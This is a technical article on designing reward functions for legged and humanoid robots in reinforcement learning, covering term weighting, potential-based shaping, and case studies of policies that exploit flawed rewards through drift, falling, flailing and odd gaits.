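Engineers often add a term to the reward to discourage each unwanted gait. osrbot's *Design Notes*, from a small open-source project, lists separate penalties for moving backwards (−2.8), limping (−1.0), spinning (−0.5) and drifting sideways (−0.3), along with one for stalling. A reward built this way can have more than 20 terms, and because PPO optimizes only the total, changing one weight alters the effect of the others.

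The short walking reward of Seo and colleagues has nine terms by a literal count:

- tracking of the commanded velocity, and of the commanded turning rate
- a target height for the swinging foot
- penalties for leaving the default pose, for feet that are not parallel and for feet that cross
- an alive bonus
- a penalty for tilting the torso
- a penalty on the action rate

They add a term only if they find it necessary. With this list, they trained the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes. The reward stayed nearly the same for both robots and for three learning algorithms, including PPO, which is evidence that the terms are not tuned to one setting.

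Training choices outside the short list of reward terms also shape the robot's behaviour. An episode ends when any part of the body other than a foot touches the ground, and training adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to encourage a symmetrical walk. One command in five is to stand still, which teaches the robot not to step on the spot. A longer reward might cover these parts of the intended behaviour with more terms. The 15-minute training time is also due in large part to Seo and colleagues' faster algorithms. Their main experiments compare learning algorithms, not reward functions, so they show that a short reward can suffice but don't measure what extra terms would contribute.

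### Energy as a substitute for style

Penalizing energy use might be enough to produce a natural gait. Horses change from a walk to a trot and then to a gallop at roughly the speeds where each gait begins to use the least energy. Fu and colleagues tested whether a robot would do the same. They trained three policies for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms, with a reward for walking straight at a target speed, an alive bonus and a penalty on mechanical power. The reward did not specify a gait.

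The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9, and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet leaving the ground. The physical robot showed the same sequences of footfalls. In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a model-based controller. The difference shrank as speed increased, and at the bounce the learned gait used 90.7 units and the model-based controller 93.9.

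Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $h$ is hip height and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. Their values were very close to those of sheep. But the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the speeds, so this match is a weaker result than the finding that a suitable gait appeared at each speed.

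The experiment does not show that minimising energy is enough. The reward also included speed and survival terms, and the set-up constrained the gait in other ways. Episodes ended if the body tilted more than 11 degrees forwards or backwards, or sank below 0.28 metres, and the policy could move each joint's target only slightly from the standing pose. The training ground also had to be uneven, since all ten runs on flat ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits even with the energy penalty. When the researchers trained a single policy to cover all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, so they had to train it first to imitate the three separate policies.

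Later work on humanoids has kept explicit terms for the feet and the body. Seo and colleagues include terms for foot height, foot alignment and posture, but none for energy. Bao and colleagues conclude in their survey of two-legged robots that learning without a reference motion still requires "intensive reward shaping for gait patterns". Two legs offer less support than four, which may make it harder for an energy penalty alone to determine the gait, though none of these studies tests that explanation. Digit's unplanned arm swing suggests that an energy penalty can still improve details of a humanoid's style when other terms have determined the basic walk.

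### How engineers choose the weights

Designers choose the weights mostly by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward that way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight groups that described how they trained driving policies had adjusted the reward's terms or weights by hand until the policy satisfied them. Only one of the ten papers that study examined closely fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, so readers could not have reproduced the other nine without asking for the missing details.

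Booth and colleagues suspected that this process fits a reward too closely to the algorithm in use. They tested the idea in a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, scoring agents by the same measure of fitness. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. The rankings of the rewards by score were largely uncorrelated between settings. If this holds for robots, a team that changes its algorithm may have to retune its weights, and comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them is unfair to the other.

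In a second study, Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward to train the best agent they could in the same world. Of these experts, 68% fitted their reward too closely to their algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. For example, an agent might earn the most reward by going to the water and drinking forever. The experts had only four reward values to set on a small grid, so designing a reward for a humanoid with ten or twenty weights is unlikely to be easier, although the study did not test that.

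The researchers traced many of the mistakes to experts grading each situation by how good it seemed, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The Gym Humanoid's constants look reasonable step by step, because being upright is good and moving forward while upright is better. The problem appears only when someone compares the total reward for a thousand safe steps with the total for a risky attempt to walk. A penalty of 0.3 that the robot can escape by falling is the same kind of mistake. A designer can find both with a few lines of arithmetic before training starts.

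*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more systematic check. A person states which sets of behaviour they prefer to others, and a metric measures how well the reward function's ranking agrees with those preferences. An engineer could use it to check whether a reward ranks a brief stumble above a motionless stand. The paper warns that the metric may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

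## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A walking robot receives a reward at every time step for following its speed command, but many other tasks have only one moment of success, such as a door opening or an object reaching a shelf. The simplest reward for such a task, called a sparse reward, is 1 when the robot succeeds and 0 at every other time step. It leaves little room for exploits because only the outcome counts, but it is hard to learn from. Until the robot succeeds by chance, every action leads to zero reward, so PPO has no information to separate good actions from bad ones. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row, each from four options, a robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

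Engineers therefore add rewards for progress, a practice called shaping. This makes the reward dense, meaning that it provides useful information at most steps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a dense reward for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The reward rises as the gripper nears an object's handle and as the object nears its target. However, a policy may learn to collect the extra reward instead of completing the task if that is easier.

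### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

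Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and about 60 metres farther away during the other, so it earns about 60 points a lap. After 17 laps it has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

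In the talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four points in a line with a goal at the end. Each move between neighbouring points gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first point therefore totals 97. If every move towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1 and returns the agent to where it started. The agent can always increase its total by doing this once more before heading for the goal.

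Giving each bonus only once would stop the accumulation. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour scores best. For example, a robot may go out of its way to collect the bonus.

### Rewarding the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The engineer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher the closer the state is to success. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

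$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. The theorem holds for any choice of $\Phi$: a policy that is optimal with $F$ added to the reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting each one as usual:

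$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The last term shrinks to zero if the episode continues indefinitely, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

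Klassen applies this to the bicycle by giving the four points potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move forward still gives a reward of 2, but a move back now gives −4. Going forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as without any bonus.

| Route | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for each move forward | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
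| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 to every route, so the direct one stays best, while the bonus reverses their order. With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop do not cancel exactly. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives their total for a loop of $L$ steps as $(\gamma^L - 1)\,\Phi(s_0)$, where the loop starts in state $s_0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going back and forth from the third point gives an extra reward of −0.12. If the potentials are positive, no loop can give a positive extra reward.

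Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Another form can still be harmless in a particular case. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus of 3 makes the direct route worth 103 and endless back-and-forth only 51, so the bicycle should still ride to the goal. With a bonus of 5, the figures are 109 and 151, so it should ride back and forth instead. An engineer who uses a plain bonus has to do this calculation for their own task, which is easy for five states and very hard for a humanoid.

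Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it passes even the strict test of Skalse and colleagues, which requires a proxy to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. But the guarantee covers only the added term, so any flaws in the original reward remain. For example, adding a potential to the Gym Humanoid's reward would not change how much standing still is worth relative to walking.

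The theorem gives no guidance on choosing $\Phi$. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, but knowing those returns would make training unnecessary, so Ng and colleagues used estimates. In a grid world where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, their potential was the negative of the estimated number of attempts needed to reach the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced learning time.

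### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof assumes that the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, disappears, but it may not if an episode ends early. Suppose a humanoid must reach a door, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a potential that rises from 0 at the start to 10 at the door. Walking there safely takes five seconds, or 250 steps, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted reward is about 0.8. If the robot lunges and falls beside the door after one second, it gets nothing under the original reward. The shaping term raises the return for falling to $0.99^{50} \times 10$, or about 6, but raises the return for walking safely only to 1.6, so falling becomes the better choice.

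The usual remedy, which Marek Grzes published in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in the last state of an episode, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains. The final step then subtracts the potential the robot had collected, so the robot again gains nothing from the lunge. If a neural network learns the potential, the engineer must set this zero explicitly, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

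If the task rewards only success, setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode gives every failed episode the same return, whether the robot fell beside the door or never left its starting point. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the potential at the end of the episode to keep encouraging the robot to move towards the goal, but this gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

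Papers differ on what the potential should be when an episode reaches its time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, say that it must be zero there too. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* leaves it unchanged and calculates that, after 324 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, the leftover shaping term can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 8% of the largest potential. If the training code adds an estimate of future return at a time-out, as Rudin and colleagues recommend, the leftover term cancels, because shaping lowers an accurate critic's estimate by exactly $\Phi(s_T)$.

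Another weakness is that the theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never find. Müller and Kudenko show that real progress earns a negative extra reward when the gain in potential is smaller than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ times the current potential. For example, a robot that walks at 1 metre per second and makes 50 decisions a second moves 0.02 metres per step. If its potential equals the metres it has covered and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward turns negative after about two metres. The return still ranks the policies correctly, but a learner that has not yet estimated it accurately gets a misleading signal.

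Setting the final potential to zero can also mislead the learner. In the grid world of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, stepping into lava ends the episode, so its potential is 0. With a potential that runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, a step into lava from halfway gives a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives only +0.12.

Even the ideal potential does not ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested it in a 25-by-25 grid world with an algorithm that estimates the return for each action. When those estimates started at 0 or 0.01, the agent learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. They recommend adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This corrects for badly chosen starting estimates but can make ending the episode look too attractive or too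 unattractive.

Engineers add some reward terms in order to change the best policy. If they rewrote a torque penalty as a potential, the best gait would strain the motors as much as it would without the penalty. So they have to decide which terms describe the behaviour they want and which only help the robot find it. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) separates the two when training a simulated infant to roll over. A completed roll earns 500 and partial progress earns 100 times the change in a progress measure, while the penalty on effort is not part of the potential.

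### A test on a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested whether these properties matter in practice. They trained the MIT Humanoid to run in simulation, with its arms fixed and the policy controlling ten leg joints. Their baseline reward contained terms for following speed and turning commands, penalties on torque and jerky actions, and a penalty of 100 for events such as tipping over. They added three shaping terms, which rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that mirror each other without twisting inwards or outwards. One group of policies received the shaping terms directly, as in an ordinary walking reward. A second group received only the change in each term from one step to the next, and a third trained on the baseline alone.

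Jeon and colleagues trained ten policies per group, each with 4,096 simulated robots for about half an hour, and scored them all on the baseline reward. The three groups finished close together. The potential-based group scored slightly higher and learned slightly faster, but they call the gain marginal. The variance between runs was 0.946 for the potential-based group, 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. With only ten runs per group, a twofold difference in variance could easily be due to chance.

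However, the policies trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance spread early in training because it gave more sideways stability. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. Potential-based shaping should leave the best policy almost unchanged, so the inward stance was probably a failure of learning and not the way to earn the most baseline reward.

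The clearest result came when the researchers varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With direct shaping, a heavy weight made the policy follow the shaping term at the expense of the baseline reward. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and rocks. The potential-based policies changed far less across the same range. They also followed the height target less closely, running at an average height of 0.639 metres against 0.596 for direct shaping, so direct shaping is the better choice when the robot must run at 0.6 metres.

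However, Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact form in the theorem. They found that discounting inside the shaping term could make learning unstable, so they set $\gamma$ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for PPO. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. Splitting the undiscounted difference into two parts shows how much:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

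The bracketed term is the one in the theorem. The rest is an ordinary reward for being in a high-potential state, with one hundredth of the weight. For the upright-torso reward, the tuned weight was 5 in the direct form and 1 in the potential form, so the part that could change the best policy had a weight of 0.01. At ten times the tuned weight, that part had a weight of 0.1, still below 0.5, the lowest weight in the direct sweep. This probably explains much of the potential form's tolerance to badly chosen weights.

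Later tests on other robots had mixed results. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) also compared direct shaping with an undiscounted potential. The potential version learned quickly and consistently at every reward scale and map size tested, while direct shaping was sensitive to both. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on robot manipulation, states that plain potential-based shaping can make training unstable, and adds a second potential that counts the milestones a robot has reached.

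*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the change in a learned score as the entire reward for a simulated four-legged robot. If it had multiplied each new score by the discount factor before subtracting the old one, as the theorem requires, every policy would have had the same return, apart from differences at the end of an episode. Omitting the factor leaves a small remainder in the return, which ranks gaits as directly rewarding the score would. The resulting policies matched or beat ones trained on an expert's reward.

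## How walking policies exploit their rewards

Potential-based terms don't change which policy is optimal, but most walking rewards consist largely of other terms, any of which can change which gait earns the most reward. When a trained robot moves in an unintended way, engineers can often trace the fault to a term whose value barely changes near its target, a joint that no term covers, or a measure of speed that a movement other than walking can also satisfy.

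### Creeping on a command to stand

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) derived two such faults mathematically and measured both on a humanoid that exists only in simulation. The robot is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy sets targets for five joints in each leg and one that twists the waist, while separate controllers move the arms and neck. Bora trained the policy with PPO on 2,048 simulated copies of the robot, which took about 14 hours on one laptop. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher without institutional support or funding. Readers can check the derivations by hand, but the measurements come from one robot and one random seed, and another training run might give different results.

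An early version of the robot crept forward whenever the command was zero. Its velocity term was the usual bell-shaped curve with $\sigma$ at 0.5 metres per second, so a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still received 0.85 of the maximum. Near the top of the curve, the loss from drifting at speed $v$ is roughly $v^2/\sigma^2$. Halving the drift cuts the loss to a quarter but only halves any side benefit proportional to speed, so at a low enough speed the benefit outweighs the loss. Bora's example of such a benefit is that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still.

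To make this precise, Bora collects every other effect of drifting in a function $g(v)$, so that the robot's total is

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v).$$

The bell curve has zero slope at $v = 0$, so the total reward has slope $g'(0)$ there. If $g'(0)$ is even slightly positive, the robot earns more by drifting forward at some speed than by standing still. When the best drift speed is small, it is about $g'(0)\,\sigma^2/2$.

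Bora's remedy is a linear penalty, $-\lambda |v|$, which applies only when the command is zero. Because this penalty does not flatten out near its target, it changes the slope at zero to $g'(0) - \lambda$. Standing still is then better than any slight drift as long as $\lambda$ exceeds $g'(0)$. In the table's example, each metre per second of drift brings a side benefit of 1 point, and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the weight Bora used.

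| Drift (m/s) | Velocity term | With the side benefit | With the linear cost as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Without the linear penalty, the robot in this example earns the most reward by drifting at about 0.13 metres per second. Halving $\sigma$ would still leave a drift of about 0.03 metres per second.

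With the linear cost, Bora measured a drift of between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. The paper doesn't report the drift speed before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The remaining drift still matters, since at the higher speed a robot told to wait for a minute ends up 2.4 metres away.

Other teams keep the bell curve and discourage stepping while the robot stands. *STEP* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk over rough ground with vision, uses the same $\sigma$ of 0.5 but penalizes the joints' distance from their standing pose when the command is close to zero. It also adds a linear penalty on turning errors once they exceed both 0.1 radians per second and half the commanded rate. *FORGE* (2026) gives a standing robot full credit for having both feet on the ground, half for one foot and none for neither. Near a zero command, Werner and colleagues shrink the target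 height for a swinging foot to the thickness of the foot, which removes the incentive to lift it.

These terms leave slow commands unsolved. *REFINE-DP* (2026), which studies humanoids that walk while handling objects, reports that low-speed velocity commands can make a robot step in place or overshoot. Some controllers ignore commands below a threshold, which stops the stepping but also makes the robot unresponsive to small adjustments. The researchers instead told the robot where to put each foot. Over ten trials with the same upper-body controller and feedback rule for the torso's position, foot placement commands gave smaller errors and more consistent arrival than velocity commands.

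In *No More Marching*, Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) attribute robots' inefficient marching over short distances to rewards for matching a speed. They instead rewarded the robot for reaching a target position and heading. This consistently beat the standard methods on energy use, time to target and number of footsteps, and the policy also ran on a physical robot. A position target also helps when a robot should stay in place. A drift of 0.04 metres per second has a negligible effect on a velocity reward at each step, but the position error keeps growing.

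### A joint that no term covers

The other fault in Bora's reward was the lack of a penalty on waist movement. The reward for walking on rough ground originally included one, but Bora removed it because it came from a configuration for a robot that turns at the hips, and the legs of Bora's own robot have no joint that twists about the vertical axis. After the change, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every time step.

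This was not visible in the training logs. The policy with the twisted waist had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8% against 5.3%). The two rewards are not strictly comparable, because the corrected reward function has a waist term that the faulty one lacked. The fall rates are easier to interpret, but with a single seed the difference could be due to chance. A joint pressed against its stop may also help balance, since it cannot wobble, although Bora did not test this.

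Bora explains the result with the same kind of argument as the drift. If no reward term depends directly on a joint's angle $q$, the angle's small effect on the rest of the return, $g(q)$, determines where the joint goes. If $g$ keeps rising in one direction, the best angle is at the end of the joint's range, even if the slope is slight. Suppose that twisting the waist by one radian is worth an extra 0.05 points a step. Twisting it to its 45-degree limit then gains the robot only 0.04 points a step, but that is still the angle with the highest return.

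A quadratic penalty, $-\mu(q - q^0)^2$, changes the outcome because it grows as the joint leaves its resting angle $q^0$. If $g$ has a constant slope $g'$, the best angle becomes

$$q^* = q^0 + \frac{g'}{2\mu}.$$

In the example, the waist settles at 0.25 radians (14 degrees) when $\mu$ is 0.1 and at about 1.4 degrees when $\mu$ is 1. A small offset remains because the penalty, like the velocity curve, is flat at its target, but this much twist matters much less than a steady drift.

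*STEP* penalises any joint that passes a soft limit, but on its own this penalty would only have moved the waist's resting place from the mechanical stop to the soft limit. Bora therefore recommends that every motorised joint have a limit penalty and either a regularisation term or a target. In the final version of the robot, the operator commands a waist angle of up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) either way, set to zero half the time, and a bell-shaped term rewards the robot for matching it. The average waist error at the end of each training stage was about 0.06 radians, or three to four degrees. When commanded to 34 degrees, the first-stage policy kept the waist between 28 and 36.

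*HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid to follow a recorded walk, similarly reports that the robot tended to drive its motors to their maximum position unless training ended episodes early. The paper gives no figures for this, and the cause may differ, since a reference motion does specify joint angles.

Not every joint that a reward omits ends up at its limit, as Digit's unplanned arm swing shows. This is compatible with Bora's argument if the return was highest somewhere in the middle of the arms' range. Engineers can seldom know the shape of $g$ in advance, which is a good reason to cover every joint. This need not take many terms. The short walking reward of Seo and colleagues has a single penalty for leaving the default pose.

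### Falling over as a way to be fast

Rewards for speed or distance have long produced movements other than walking. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims used simulated evolution to design the bodies and control systems of virtual creatures. A program tested each creature in a simulated world for around ten seconds and bred the next generation from the best fifth. To evolve walkers, Sims selected for horizontal speed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that creatures grew tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over.

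A taller body can score a higher average speed just by falling over. A rigid pole ten metres tall that topples without slipping moves its centre of mass five metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over a ten-second test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. To prevent this, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began the test.

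Height also helped the simulated creatures in Sims's *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), which competed for control of a cube. Some evolved to be very tall and fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims started taller creatures further back.

Lehman and colleagues looked for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 that researchers had sent in. Their collection therefore shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

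### The cheetah on its back

Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner that learned to cartwheel, has also learned to travel on its back. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) gives the reward for a common version as

$$r = \dot{x} - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where $\dot{x}$ is forward speed and $a$ is the list of joint torques. No term depends on which way up the body is. Episodes don't end when the cheetah falls, either, since *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that the environment has no termination condition.

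*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a run in which a simulated cheetah flipped over and then moved forward upside down. Irpan guesses that the policy first learned to fall forward consistently, because falling forward during random movements earned more than standing still. He thinks it then learned to do a backflip with one large push, which earned slightly more. Once it flipped every time, it always ended up upside down, and from there wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running.

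Irpan thinks the policy was stuck in a local optimum, where every small change to its behaviour lowered the return even though running on its feet would have earned more. He doesn't call this reward hacking. The cartwheeling cheetah, by contrast, earned more than the policies before it. Both behaviours were possible because the reward had no term for the body's orientation. Such a term would have made cartwheels less rewarding and given the fallen cheetah a reason to turn over. Ending the episode when the cheetah fell would have prevented it from learning on its back. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adapted the environment by labelling any state in which the cheetah had tipped past 120 degrees as irreversible, and set the robot upright whenever the learner requested a reset.

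### Flailing arms

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained a simulated humanoid with 21 motorised joints at DeepMind. They wanted to know whether difficult terrain could produce skills such as jumping and crouching without a reward for each one. Their reward for the humanoid was

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u \rVert^2 + 0.02.$$

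Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are forward and sideways speed, $y$ is the distance from the centre of the track, $u$ is the list of control signals, and $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 metres per second. The alive bonus is only 0.02 a step, while running at 3 metres per second adds nearly 3. Standing still earned almost nothing, whereas in the Gym Humanoid it earned most of what walking did. Episodes ended if the humanoid's head came too close to its feet or, in other versions, to the ground, so it could not move along on its belly.

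Heess and colleagues' humanoid learned to run, jump gaps and weave between walls. But only a small penalty on control signals discouraged it from moving its arms, and videos of its flailing became well known. Heess and colleagues wrote that the humanoid was prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification or get stuck in local optima, resulting in "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". A later paper, *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning*, calls the flailing a probable local optimum and reports similar behaviour in the RoboSimian robot trained with PPO.

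Heess and colleagues trained the humanoid repeatedly from different random starting points, and the gaits varied widely. Some of the odd gaits took longer to learn or ended with lower returns, which suggests that training had got stuck. Others did as well as the rest, which suggests that the reward did not favour one style over another. Better training might fix the first problem, but if several gaits earn the same return, only a change to the reward or the training conditions will reliably produce the one the designers want.

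### Stamping, hopping and jerking since 2025

Current rewards contain terms against most of these behaviours, and some recent papers report what happens when one is missing or too weak.

*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) compares a humanoid trained with all its reward terms to the same humanoid trained without the term for foot height or without the penalty for stumbling. With all the terms, a step lasted about a quarter of a second and the robot put its foot down gently. Removing either term led to faster steps with spikes in the impact force, which the researchers considered a danger to the hardware. The reward also included a term for resembling recorded motion, but it did not prevent the hard landings.

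Engineers penalise hard landings directly in several ways. *HiLo* penalises force on a foot above 550 newtons, in proportion to the excess, and also penalises any foot speed during ground contact. *STEP* subtracts 3 points whenever the horizontal force on a foot exceeds half the vertical force, as it may when a toe catches an edge. This penalty is larger than the 2.2 points a robot can earn in the same step by following its speed and turning commands perfectly. For a four-legged robot that crosses stepping stones, *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) adds one term to slow the feet at touchdown and another to discourage oscillating actions.

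Hopping can satisfy a forward-speed term as well as walking does. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) rewarded a simulated biped for staying upright and moving forward, and penalised it for torque. It also added a term to encourage the legs to alternate and a penalty for having neither foot on the ground. Wu and colleagues trained their robot to jump with a reward for take-off speed that gives some credit even below 1 metre per second. A hop at 1 metre per second rises only 5 centimetres, far short of the 27.5-centimetre target. The jump repeats every four seconds and the robot stands for part of that time, so it could add to its total reward with small hops in between. Wu and colleagues penalise hops during the standing phase.

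A reward term that fixes one fault can create another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to step onto a sequence of targets. To stop it from lifting its feet off a target immediately, the researchers rewarded it for keeping them there. They also penalised slipping feet and jerky actions. A robot that never moves collects the reward for staying and avoids both penalties, so the researchers added a reward for starting to swing a leg. An alive bonus can also encourage standing still, but here the cause was a combination of terms that each had a sensible purpose.

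Whether a gap in the reward leads to a bad gait also depends on the algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) describes training the Unitree G1 with a reward that others had tuned for PPO. With PPO, the robot walked naturally. With FastTD3, a faster algorithm that learns from stored experience, the same reward produced abrupt arm movements and a gait that the researchers judged unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties made the gait smoother, but with the new reward PPO trained slowly and its policy walked too slowly. The original reward had evidently never ruled out jerky arms, but PPO had not produced them. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that designers tune rewards to their algorithms, although Seo and colleagues' short reward worked with three algorithms.

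A stronger algorithm can also improve the gait. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated sprinter on one objective with three algorithms. The two that learn from stored experience reached higher returns than PPO and produced more athletic running, while PPO settled on shorter, less dynamic strides. They also finished in about 12 hours, compared with 36 to 48 for PPO. The gait with the higher return was also closer to what the researchers wanted, so PPO's weaker gait was a failure of training. In the FastTD3 experiment, changing the algorithm exposed a fault in the reward. An engineer who sees an ugly gait cannot tell whether the training or the reward is at fault without comparing returns.

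### When an ugly gait is a failure

For some projects, a robot that moves at the commanded speed without falling has done its job, and its looks don't matter. Sims used "walking" for any kind of movement over land, and he counted creatures that hobbled or rocked themselves forward as successes. He objected only to those that fell over. Heess and colleagues were testing whether complex skills could emerge from a simple reward, so the jumps still counted as evidence when the arms flailed. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) described such movements as potentially very robust, though often not human-like, in a DeepMind article on the same research, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*.

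The objection is weaker when a gait also scores poorly on the reward itself. The cheetah on its back and the PPO sprinter both earned less reward than another policy did or could have, so accepting their gaits means giving up speed as well as style.

An odd gait matters more when the policy has to run on a physical robot, because it often causes problems that a reward based only on speed and falls leaves out. *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, in which DeepMind looked back on the flailing humanoid five years later, called its movements amusing but impractical for robotics. The article points out that jittery motion can damage a robot or its surroundings, or at least drain its battery.

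The twisted waist is the hardest case to judge because, according to Bora's logs, the robot performed no worse with it and may have fallen less often. But Bora also wanted the robot to aim its torso on command, which it cannot do with its waist fixed at one end of its range. A team that only wanted a robot to stay up on rough ground could reasonably have kept the policy.

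## Rewards for handling objects and how they are exploited

The walking rewards described so far concern the robot's own body. A robot that handles objects also has to change something outside itself, and it can often make the same change in many ways. A humanoid that has to deliver a box can carry it, but it can also kick it, drag it, lean on it with its chest or throw it.

### Contact, order and force

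Successful handling depends heavily on which parts of the robot touch the object. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* notes that most robots are allowed to touch the world only with predefined parts, such as foot soles or fingertips, whereas people also hold a door open with a hip or an elbow. If any part of the body can make contact, the number of possible combinations becomes very large, and a reward based only on the object's position does not distinguish between them. The order of contacts also matters, because a robot that lets go of a box too early drops it.

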